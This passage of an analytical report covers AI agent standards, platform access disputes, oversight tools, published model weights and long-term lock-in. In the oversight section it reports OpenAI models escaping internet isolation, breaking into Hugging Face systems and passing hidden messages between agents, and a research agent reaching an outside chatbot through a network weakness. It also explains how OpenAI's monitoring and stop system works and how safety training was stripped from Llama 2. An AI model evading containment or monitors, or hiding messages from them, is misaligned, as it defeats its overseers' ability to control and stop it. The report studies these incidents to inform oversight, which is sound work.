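| Agent to tool | MCP | The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation | Over 10,000 public servers by December 2025 |
| Agent to agent | Agent2Agent | The Linux Foundation | Over 100 companies backed it by June 2025 |
| User's context to a new agent | AGENTS.md and Agent Skills for instructions; none for memory | The Agentic AI Foundation for AGENTS.md; Anthropic created Agent Skills | Over 60,000 software projects used AGENTS.md by December 2025 |

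These counts come from the standards' sponsors and are at least about a year old. They also measure different things. The Agent2Agent figure is the number of companies that have announced support, whether or not they use it, while the MCP figure is the number of servers that have been built.

Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP in December 2025, when it set up the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The transfer makes it much harder for one company to charge for the protocol or withdraw it, but it doesn't give ordinary users a say, because the people who maintain such standards mostly work for companies that sell agents or services.

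### The promise to make context portable

In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion, a maker of shared notes and documents software, published a letter called Interoperable Context. The companies want customers to be able to change agents without losing the "context" they have built up. They define context broadly, to include a person's habits, preferences and idea of a good email. They commit to adopting and extending existing standards, and to developing new ones together where none exist.

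The commitment is hard to test because the four companies set no deadline, name no products that will change, and propose no way to check whether they have kept it.

Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple have not signed the letter. Anthropic's absence is odd because it created MCP and Agent Skills, two of the four standards that the letter describes as widely adopted. The letter is new and invites others to join, so a company's absence doesn't mean much yet.

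OpenAI's presence is more surprising. Katz and Shapiro's work implies that the company with the most users gains the least from compatibility, and ChatGPT still gets more than half of the web visits to the leading chatbots. Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion have less to lose from it. Notion's shared documents become more valuable if every agent can read them, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everybody.

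An exception in the letter may help explain why OpenAI signed. The signatories don't think all data has to be portable, and they say "conversation histories, memories, personalization, and other internal states" could stay inside one company's product. OpenAI has more of this material than any of the other three, so it can support the letter and still keep what would be hardest for a rival to reproduce.

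There is a decent case for some exception, because an agent's memory may contain a colleague's medical news or a client's prices, which a careless transfer could expose. But keeping a memory private from other companies is different from withholding it from the user, who could decide where to take it.

The exception matters because it covers much of the work of switching. The surveying firm with 200 employees faced 2,020 hours of work to change providers. If new standards made all its skills and automated workflows work immediately with any agent, the firm would save 360 hours, or 18% of the total. It would still have to spend 400 hours explaining its clients and projects again, and that work gets harder every year as people forget or leave. A household with no workflows and few skills would save even less.

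The line between instructions and memory is also somewhat arbitrary. A rule like "no flights before nine" is portable if the user writes it in an instructions file, but if the agent infers it after the user cancels three early flights, it counts as memory and may not transfer. The user can ask the agent to write down what it has learned, but can't easily tell whether the list is complete.

European law fills part of this gap. Under the EU's general data protection rules, people can demand a copy of the personal data they have provided to a company. Under regulators' guidance, this right doesn't cover what the company has inferred from the data, so a user might get their conversations but not the agent's conclusions. The conversations could still be enough, because a capable new agent could read several years of them and reach many of the same conclusions. For individuals, access to the full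 conversation history may therefore matter more than a standard format for memory.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A personally owned agent is of little use if the websites its owner needs can refuse it. In the case Amazon brought against Perplexity in November 2025, American judges have begun to consider whether websites may refuse such agents.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. When a user asks its assistant to buy something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on how to navigate the site. Comet didn't tell Amazon that an agent was at work, which would have made it easy to block. Amazon found another way to detect it, but Perplexity got around the block within 24 hours, according to FitzGerald (2026), in *The Corner Newsletter*, which the Open Markets Institute publishes.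 (The companies dispute whether Perplexity changed Comet's identification on purpose.)

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from the 1980s, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. She relied on an earlier ruling about Power Ventures, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the user, blocked by the platform* (2026). Power Ventures had sent messages through Facebook with its users' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop.

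An appeals court suspended the order and then overturned it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, reasoned that the law applies to a person who enters a computer, and that this person was the customer because Comet's assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. Judge Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminals for merely asking an agent for help.

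On 10 September the court rejected another request from Amazon and left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision protects the maker of an agent from one kind of lawsuit, but it doesn't require a shop to give the agent access. Judge Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon soon did so, blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, in September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. The day after the block, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law.

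The appeal judges' reasoning also depends on where the agent runs. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, so OpenAI's machines would contact the shop directly, and a court might decide that OpenAI had accessed the shop's computers. Judge Smith left open what would happen if a company had more control over its agent than Perplexity did. For now, agents on people's own computers may therefore face less risk under American anti-hacking law than fleets in the cloud, though a shop can still block either kind if it can detect it.

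### Why platforms refuse agents

Amazon's most serious argument is about security. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect customers' passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon also argued that an agent that disguises itself interferes with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks. Amazon makes similar complaints about Muse, although Meta had already said that its agent can use stored passwords without seeing them.

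These risks are plausible, but Amazon gave the appeal judges little evidence of them. Only one of the security problems its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Amazon also showed that its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet, but the cost of blocking an agent doesn't show how much it would cost to serve one.

Amazon also complains in its letter that agents shop badly. For example, it says Comet didn't offer to add a product to a delivery the customer was already expecting, which could have saved a trip. Judge Smith doubted that customers would blame Amazon for the mistakes of an assistant they had chosen.

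Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out, since an agent can buy a kettle without its user ever seeing a sponsored product or an offer to join Amazon Prime. Perplexity says this is why Amazon sued. FitzGerald notes that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites, and that Amazon's terms give it "sole discretion" to refuse even agents that identify themselves. Perplexity's disguise can't be the whole explanation. By November 2025 Amazon had also taken steps against automated visitors tied to Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). Some of these, though, were collecting web pages and not shopping for anyone.

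Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works fairly well for a company like Meta, whose agent could send millions of customers to the same shop. It works less well for a person with their own agent, who is more like someone sending a friend to collect dinner.

Shops still lose money when agents ignore adverts. Suppose a shop earns £2 from the goods in each order and £1 from the adverts a customer sees while shopping. If an agent ignores the adverts, the shop loses £1. It could charge agents £1 per order and be no worse off, and customers who value the agent's help at more than £1 would still use it. A fee would therefore deal with this objection better than a ban, unless the shop's aim is to keep a rival away from its customers.

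### Who should decide whether an agent may act

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) analyze the dispute without judging whose motives are better. They ask who should decide whether people may let an agent use their accounts or must use them by hand. They call the platform's power to exclude agents a residual control right, which economists define as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Contracts leave a lot open here because nobody knows what agents will be able to do in three years or how websites will change.

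A right of access affects who invests. Suppose a customer and an agent's maker could spend £60 adapting the agent to one shop, and would get £100 of benefit from it. If the shop can't refuse the agent, they gain £40. If the shop can refuse, it might wait until they have spent the £60 and then demand half of the £100 in return for access. They would be left with £50, a loss of £10. If they expect this, they won't spend the £60, and the £40 gain is lost. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

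Giving users an unconditional right to send agents can also leave the agents' makers with too little reason to invest in security. Suppose £20 of extra security would prevent £50 of fraud, but only £10 of that fraud would fall on the agent's maker. The maker would have no financial reason to spend the £20, and the shop and its other customers would bear most of the loss.

Zhang and Xu propose a compromise called certified delegation. To be certified, an agent would have to show that its user had authorised it and could withdraw that permission, that it kept records others could audit, and that it limited its requests and collected only the data it needed. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still refuse uncertified agents. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, this arrangement does better than control by either side alone. They chose the numbers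 in the simulations themselves, so the results illustrate the argument but don't measure how much anyone would gain.

They don't think one rule suits every platform. A shopping agent mostly handles its own user's business. An agent inside a messaging service such as China's WeChat also reads what the user's friends have written, and those friends never agreed to it, so messaging platforms have a stronger case for control.

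Certification could also harm the people it is meant to help. If it cost £100,000 a year, a company with ten million users would pay a penny per user, while someone running an agent at home could not afford it. A group of owners could get shared software certified once. But each owner can replace any part of their agent, and the certificate might not cover the altered version. It would be better to certify how an agent logs in, pays and stops, but not its model or memory.

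Data portability wouldn't solve the access problem, because a shop can give customers a complete copy of their order history and still refuse to let their agents place orders.

### Europe's rules and the case for neutrality

The order requiring Google to open parts of Android to rival assistants was based on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for "gatekeepers", very large companies that control important routes between businesses and customers. It is much less certain whether the Act reaches the new agent companies. ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* explains that the Act covers a fixed list of services, and a company can't become a gatekeeper through an AI product unless that product fits one of them. The Act covers Gemini inside Android because it covers Android. A separate assistant from OpenAI or Anthropic would have to count as a search engine, a browser or a virtual assistant.

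"Virtual assistant" seems the most natural category for agents. The Act defines it as software that processes requests and gives access to other services or controls devices, which describes a dot fairly well. Lawyers disagree about how broadly they can interpret the existing categories, and the European Commission decided in 2026 not to extend the Act to generative AI. For now, OpenAI can benefit from Google's duty to open Android without a similar duty to open ChatGPT.

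ICLE thinks it is too early for more rules. Nearly every obligation in the Act responds to something a particular technology company did, and agents may cause different problems. ICLE also expects early regulation to discourage innovation before anyone knows what the market will look like.

Regulators' uncertainty about which design is best is a good argument against detailed rules about how agents must work. It is a weaker argument against a simple right of access, which doesn't require regulators to know the best design. Waiting also has a drawback, because in Arthur's model the intervention needed to change a market grows with every user the leader gains.

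Other proposals would apply neutrality rules to the companies that supply AI models. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose banning unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality, as governments did with railways and telephone companies. Suppliers could not cut off a customer for competing with them or use the customer's data to copy its product. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding agent that used Anthropic's Claude. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a business that was about to join a rival.

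The comparison with railways is a bit strained. A farmer in 1880 often had only one railway within reach, while an agent's maker can choose from several good models and some that anyone can download. Still, Windsurf's case shows that a personally owned agent with a rented model depends on the model provider's decisions. To be safe from a cut-off, an owner needs an agent that can change models quickly.

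FitzGerald would apply the same principle to shops and other platforms, requiring them to admit all agents on equal terms. A platform could comply by refusing every outside agent, so the rule might not achieve much unless it required platforms to treat outside agents the same as their own. FitzGerald argues that the rule would also have to apply to the makers of agents.

### Can an open standard lock in a poor design?

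Nobody owned the QWERTY layout or Stephenson's gauge by the time they became standard, but people were still locked into them. Open standards prevent one company from controlling the design, but they also have no owner with a strong reason to pay for a better one.

A closer example is the internet's original addressing system, IPv4, which has room for about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. Engineers published a replacement, IPv6, in the 1990s. Both standards are open and free to use, yet roughly half of Google's users still connected through IPv4 in the mid-2020s. One reason is that engineers found a way for many devices in a home or office to share one address. Sharing let people keep equipment that still worked, but it also removed much of the pressure to move to the better system.

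Today's agent protocols may have similar weaknesses. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that software interfaces have traditionally relied on protocols, while agents also need contracts. A protocol specifies how two programs exchange messages. An agent that makes its own plans needs clearer limits, because nobody can list in advance everything it might try. For example, a household might let its agent charge the car at any time before six, provided it spends no more than £3 and never cuts off a neighbour. A format with only "start" and "stop" cannot express these conditions.

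But a poor first version doesn't have to last. When Anthropic released MCP, it didn't specify how a service on the internet should check who was calling it. The protocol's developers added a method four months later and revised it that summer. Foster also points out that new ideas in computing usually join the old ones without replacing them, so contracts could be added on top of existing protocols.

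Gateways between agent protocols should be cheap to build, because they are software that agents can largely write. They are less good at making up for what one side can't express. Suppose an agent sends the £3 limit to a charger that accepts only "start" and "stop". The gateway can monitor the price and send "stop" when the bill reaches £3, which works well enough. But it can't get a guarantee from the charger that a neighbour won't be cut off, because the charger has no information about neighbours.

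A gateway also has to hold the permissions for both sides. If most agents reached most shops through one company's gateway, that company could charge for access or refuse it. The rotary converter helped large power stations replace small generators, and a gateway for agents could concentrate control in the same way.

### What would be hard to change later

David's three conditions apply unevenly to these standards and rules:

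| | Must the parts fit each other? | Does adoption attract more adoption? | Is it hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message formats, such as MCP | Yes | Yes, strongly | Not very, since gateways can translate |
| Formats for skills and instructions | Only loosely, since agents can read plain text | A little | No |
| What a protocol can express about permissions and limits | Yes, at every step between user and service | Yes | Increasingly, as payment and security systems come to rely on it |
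| Rules on who may refuse an agent | Yes, since an agent can't act where it is refused | Yes, if shops admit only popular agents | Easy on paper, but harder once businesses depend on the rules |

MCP could therefore become the standard for decades without doing much harm, if its developers keep improving it and other protocols can connect to it. How it handles permissions deserves more attention than its message format. If chargers and payment systems that last 15 years can recognise only a company's account, a household that wants to run its own agent will have to wait for them to wear out or persuade somebody to build a gateway.

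Access rules could have lasting effects even though they look like the easiest of these things to change. Amazon could admit every agent tomorrow by editing its terms, but the makers of independent agents are deciding now whether to invest. If the big shops and banks admit only a few companies' agents for ten years, most independent makers will close or never start, and users will build up their memories and habits with the admitted agents. If a law then opened every website to all agents, few good independent ones would be left for people to use.

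## Oversight: who can see, correct and stop deployed agents

Oversight is how people see what agents do, correct them and stop them. If an agent orders 400 kettles by mistake, its owner needs to find out what happened, stop it from ordering more and return the kettles. A shop that admits every agent also needs to know who is responsible for the mistake. Much of this oversight depends on systems outside the agent.

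### What oversight needs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, and training a model to behave well to teaching people to drive. It describes nine kinds of infrastructure, and several would help with the kettles.

An agent ID tells one agent from another, even when both run on the same model for different customers. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that is legally responsible, much as a number plate links a car to a driver. The shop doesn't have to see the person's name, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action. Without such a link, one person could pose as thousands of customers. Certification vouches for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use and what data it collects. (Zhang and Xu's certified delegation is one version of this.)

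An oversight layer lets someone step in before the agent acts, for example by approving any purchase over £50. A rollback undoes an action afterwards, for example by returning an unopened kettle to the shop. But Foster points out that some effects of an agent's actions may be impossible to undo. Nobody can unsend a confidential email, for instance. Investigating a mistake also requires logs, which record what the agent did and on whose instructions.

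These tools differ in how many people need to adopt them for them to be useful. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful immediately, even if few others have them, while an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. For example, a household can set a spending limit for its agent on its own, but it needs each bank's cooperation for the agent's ID to be accepted.

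Companies have made the most visible progress on tools they can use alone. OpenAI builds approval steps into its dots. It also generally requires its own staff to use Codex with Auto-Review, a tool that checks risky-looking actions and refers them back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects as of March 2026. Many isolated their agents from the rest of the computer to some degree, but few had auditing that gave a high level of assurance. An owner who downloads one of these projects may therefore be able to contain an agent but not prove later what it did. More capable projects didn't necessarily have more mature controls.

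Identity is harder because many companies have to agree on it. Payment systems are an early testing ground. In September 2025 Google announced a payments protocol in which the user signs a digital record of what an agent may buy. A month later Visa announced a way for shops to check that a request comes from an agent Visa has approved. Both help a shop decide whether to trust an agent, but Visa's method also gives Visa influence over whose agents can shop. Someone who runs their own agent would need a way to get Visa's approval.

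### The same fault in three arrangements

Suppose a software fault makes a charging agent miscalculate on one night in a thousand. A household that owns its agent would see this about once every three years and might blame the charger. A company running 100,000 of these agents would have about 100 cases every night, so it could spot a pattern in its logs within days. Owners could get some of the same benefit if enough of them reported incidents to a shared database.

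The company could also correct all its agents overnight. Automatic updates would let separate owners do nearly the same, but would give whoever writes the updates some control over every agent that accepts them.

| | Personally owned | Fleet-operated | Centrally coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices a fault? | The owner, or whoever the agent harms | The company, from many customers' logs | The central operator, or the whole group if the fault is serious |
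| How fast can someone correct it everywhere? | Only as fast as the slowest owner | Within hours, for that company's agents | Within hours, with one repair |
| What if the overseer makes a mistake? | One agent may misbehave | Every customer may receive the mistake | The whole group may suffer at once |
| What if the overseer abuses the power? | Shops and banks can refuse the agent, but can't switch it off | Customers can leave if they have a good alternative | A member may have to give up the shared service to escape |

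Being able to correct a whole fleet quickly is an advantage only if the company's correction is right. If the company misdiagnoses the charging fault, 100,000 households could wake up to uncharged cars, whereas an owner who makes the same mistake affects one car and perhaps a few neighbours.

### How OpenAI stops its own agents

OpenAI built the best-documented central system for stopping agents for use in its research. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains how the company has since tightened its rules for training, testing and release.

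OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that tracks every research job that uses a model. A separate monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the working models. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output, the computers running its model check whether it still has permission, and refuse. Stopping a job this way can take up to 35 seconds because those computers store permissions temporarily, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Because the check happens where the model runs, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it.

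If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the models it covers stop too. This rule is sensible in a laboratory, where a shutdown mainly wastes research time. It would be riskier for a public fleet, because a fault in the safety system could stop millions of people's agents at once, in the middle of tasks.

An incident in September suggests that stopping an agent quickly takes more than a fast switch. A research agent exploited a weakness in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If people spent most of that time deciding what to do, a 35-second switch would have saved very little time. Under OpenAI's current rules, the system stops a job automatically, without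 waiting for that decision, if monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. In the July incident, the models wrote files to an internal software store and used them to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Switching off an agent wouldn't delete the messages it had written.

Control Room covers research, not the agents customers use. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system that it can already take offline, 凤凰网 reports. Deciding to do that would be harder than pausing research. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. Nobody knows whether it would switch off agents for that long if paying customers relied on them to run their businesses.

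OpenAI also mostly oversees itself. An internal safety group can review decisions about each stage of a model's release, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. Any employee can propose that the company make an incident public, but if people disagree, the internal group decides. Outsiders sometimes get to investigate, as the research groups METR and Redwood Research did after the July incident, and their reports are more useful to a customer than the company's assurances. An agent's owner can inspect its logs without asking anyone, although few people would know what to look for.

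### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A company that can restrict or stop an agent also has power over customers who depend on that agent. This power became a political problem for Anthropic when it refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

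The appeal judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and saboteurs. The majority replied that only a supplier's conduct matters, not its motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive attacks. She warned that any contractor could now count as a risk if it were able and willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. CCIA, a trade body for technology companies, has an interest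 in protecting suppliers, but its concern follows directly from the majority's reasoning.

Anthropic didn't want a government to use its model without limits, and the Pentagon didn't want a private company to decide what the military could do. Both concerns were reasonable, and giving either side sole control over the agent leaves the other side's concern unaddressed.

The ruling concerns one American procurement law, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. But it could still influence how people deploy agents. A ministry that fears its supplier's control has a reason to run models on its own computers, where nobody outside can switch them off. This wouldn't remove every restriction, because a model will still refuse what its maker trained it to refuse until someone retrains it. Suppliers now know that they can lose a very large customer by keeping control over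 a model.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its output. If an agent is hosted, meaning its weights stay on its operator's computers, the operator can correct it, restrict it or withdraw it from everyone. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model. The company can ask people to delete their copies, but it can't make them.

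A company that hosts a model can publish it later, but can't regain sole control of it after doing so.

Failing to correct every copy of a model matters much more for deliberate misuse than for accidents. Suppose people have downloaded a million copies of a model with a flaw, and 99% of them install a corrected version, leaving 10,000 uncorrected copies. If the flaw makes agents book the wrong trains, the recall has prevented most of the harm. But if it helps people write software that steals from banks, the remaining 10,000 owners will probably include the people who most want to do so.

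Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers only limited protection once its weights are public. In 2023 a small group of researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Operators of hosted models have other defences, but these don't constrain someone running a downloaded model. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI blocks requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, investigates suspicious behaviour across several accounts, and offers its most sensitive cybersecurity and life-science services only to experts it has vetted.

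The case for publishing weights is still strong. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its users, and Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a company that built on its models, but nobody can do either with a model that people have already downloaded. Downloadable models also let small companies compete without training their own.

Running an agent at home can also protect privacy, because the agent can handle its owner's medical letters without sending them to anybody. Central monitoring requires the operator to examine what agents are doing. OpenAI, for example, monitors its most advanced models in most uses inside and outside the company.

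Published weights also protect people from an abusive overseer. A government that wanted to switch off its opponents' agents could send one order to a company that hosted them all, but it would have a much harder time finding and stopping thousands of copies on private computers. Criminals' agents would be harder to stop for the same reason, and no technical design can protect people from an abusive government without giving criminals some of the same protection.

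The balance between benefit and danger depends on what the model can do. A model that is good at booking trains and poor at breaking into computers offers most of these benefits with little danger. The case for waiting to publish is much stronger for a model that could give many people serious help with a biological weapon, because its developer can still publish it later if the danger proves smaller than expected.

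But if the public has no good models to download for ten years, people will build up their memories, permissions and habits with fleet operators, and few of them may switch to an excellent model published in 2036. Releasing weights a year or two after a model's hosted launch might be a reasonable compromise in many cases. The delay would give banks and software companies time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit, though it wouldn't make a truly dangerous model any safer to publish.

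Systems outside the agent can reduce some of the harm. Chan and colleagues suggest that certification could warn other agents and businesses not to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, as browsers warn people about insecure websites. This would hinder a downloaded agent that needed to shop or open bank accounts, but it would do much less to stop one from giving its owner instructions for an attack.

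### What early users mean by human control

People may also disagree about what they want to oversee. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) studied two Reddit communities that became active on 30 January 2026. One was for users of OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own machine, an arrangement close to personal ownership. The other discussed Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans mostly watch.

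Shi and DiFranzo collected 698 discussion threads up to 6 February. They used a statistical method to group words that often appear together into topics, and one analyst matched each topic to a theme such as "human control" or "reliability". In the OpenClaw community, 55% of the discussion fell under human control and 35% under delegating tasks. In the Moltbook community, 79% fell under reliability and 20% under human control. Randomly reshuffling the threads almost never produced a difference that large between the communities.

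The communities also seemed to mean different things by control. OpenClaw users mostly wanted to restrict agents with permissions and spending limits, and to be able to reverse their mistakes. Moltbook's observers cared more about whether they could trust what agents posted and who was responsible for it.

Eight days of discussion can't establish Shi and DiFranzo's conclusion that expectations about oversight "crystallize early". The study compares two communities at one time, so it doesn't show that they began with the same views and grew apart, or that their differences lasted. The communities were also discussing very different products. The themes are uncertain because the shared analysis used only three topics, and a separate analysis of Moltbook posts found that security and privacy attracted the most votes.

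The results are still a reason not to design one kind of oversight for every agent. A stop button would help someone whose OpenClaw agent was deleting files, but it wouldn't tell a Moltbook reader who was behind a post.

### Changing the law after its adoption

Legal oversight may be easier to change than the technology it regulates. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties to build logging and human oversight into "high-risk" systems. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Six days earlier, an amendment postponing them to 2 December 2027 came into force, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. An ordinary shopping agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk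 in either category.

The amendment shows that lawmakers can revise oversight rules even before the rules take effect. They loosened the Act in some ways but also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

But postponing the rules is easy because companies don't have to do anything new. Adding a duty later could be much harder. If an employer installs hiring agents without proper logs during the extra 16 months, it may have to rebuild the agents in 2027, which would give it a reason to ask for another delay. More businesses would then oppose new duties, even though the law would still be formally simple to change.

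### Identity, logs and stopping under David's three conditions

Identity systems come closest to meeting all of David's conditions for lock-in. Agents, shops and banks have to recognise the same IDs, and an ID becomes more useful to agents as more shops accept it. Investment also becomes hard to reverse as people attach accounts, permissions and payment records to their agents' IDs. A translation service could connect two identity systems, but only if the operators of each trusted the other's checks. The most important early choice is therefore who can issue an ID. If an ID has to come from an account with a large company, anyone who later wants to own an agent will need that company's permission to use it.

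Logging rules are much easier to change. A household can keep better records without waiting for its neighbours, and a regulator can demand more detail starting next month. Logs need to be compatible only when investigators have to combine them from several companies, and a common format can usually solve that later. But nobody can recover events that an agent never recorded. Keeping everything is also risky, because a company can't take back private records once someone has stolen them.

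A fleet operator can add a stop system without help from shops or customers, as OpenAI did in its research. Taking that power away is harder if the operator also holds the customers' memory and permissions, and governments may not want to. Smith and Wansley thought a few robotaxi fleets would be easier to regulate than millions of motorists, and a regulator might similarly prefer calling three companies to calling ten million owners. The more agents those companies ran, the more useful their stop systems would be to the regulator. These increasing returns would not depend on how well the agents serve their users.

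Publishing a model's weights can cause lock-in without the first two conditions. A single company can publish them in an afternoon, and the decision is final even if hardly anyone downloads them. Lock-in to a keyboard layout or an identity system builds up through many people's choices, and for a while a modest effort can still change its course.

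## Years, decades or longer: how durable could an early arrangement be

A company can never take back a model it has published, but the effects of most other early decisions about agents could fade over time. The term "lock-in" makes it hard to discuss how long that would take, because people use it to describe a customer stuck with a product until next year, a standard that lasts for decades, and a political order that never ends.

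| Span | What persists | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | A customer's use of one product | The contract runs out, or a rival becomes worth the trouble |
| Decades | A standard or ownership pattern that many parties rely on | New technology, or an authority that can make everybody change |
| Indefinitely | Who holds power, and which values they enforce | Nothing inside the civilisation |

*Here Are The Pathways*, an overview of research on the risk of lock-in, reserves the term "lock-in" for features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. Even QWERTY, at about 150 years, doesn't qualify yet. Evidence about one span is weak evidence about the others. The surveying firm that would need 16 months to recover the cost of changing agents is locked in for now, but that figure has little bearing on who will run agents in 2060, let alone in 3000.

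### Institutions that never wear out

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue for the longest span in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years.

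Such an institution would have to remember its goals exactly, which computers can do by keeping several copies. Suppose each copy of a yes-or-no rule has a 1% chance of flipping in a given year, and the institution restores all the copies each year to match the majority. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 100,000 years with five. The copies have to be far apart, because one meteor could destroy everything in a single building. Finnveden and colleagues would store entire AI minds as well as written rules, so that officials centuries later could ask what the founders would have wanted in a case nobody foresaw.

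The institution would also have to keep acting on its goals. Its AI officials' goals might shift as they learned from experience. To check them, the institution could start up an untouched copy of the original system and ask for its judgment. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument is the least certain. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the goals its makers intend, and the researchers can't rule out every source of drift.

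It would also have to survive its enemies. Past governments fell because of invasions, rebellions, new technologies and the deaths of their leaders. An institution that already had most of the world's economic and military power, and whose AI staff never aged or mutinied, would avoid most of these dangers. (Death may matter less than one would expect. They cite an analysis in which the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged.)

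They claim only that all this is feasible and say little about whether anyone would do it. Their strongest conclusion assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself.

### A definition based on uncertainty

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before that time and much less so afterwards. They do not mention how hard an arrangement is to leave.

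Suppose a very well-informed observer in 2026 gives personally owned, fleet-operated and centrally coordinated agents each a one-in-three chance of being the main arrangement in the year 2500. If a treaty in 2040 raises the odds for central coordination to 98%, lock-in happens in 2040, even if the central system doesn't open until 2050. It also counts as lock-in if people could leave the system freely but are almost certain never to want to, a case that an economist looking for barriers to leaving would miss.

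The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he would rather drop the word "lock-in". In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that it suggests a trap with no way out, while he worries most about cases in which powerful people could change course but never choose to. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work well either, because a society could be stuck in a cycle of booms and busts without staying the same for long. And no sharp line separates a "significant" fall in uncertainty from a smaller one.

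His own term, persistent path-dependence, covers effects that could easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse. David's idea of path dependence requires only something like the first of these conditions. A railway gauge that lasted a million years would also meet the second, but probably not the third.

MacAskill thinks such effects are fairly likely to begin this century. Rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. They wouldn't need permanent control at the start, because a government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

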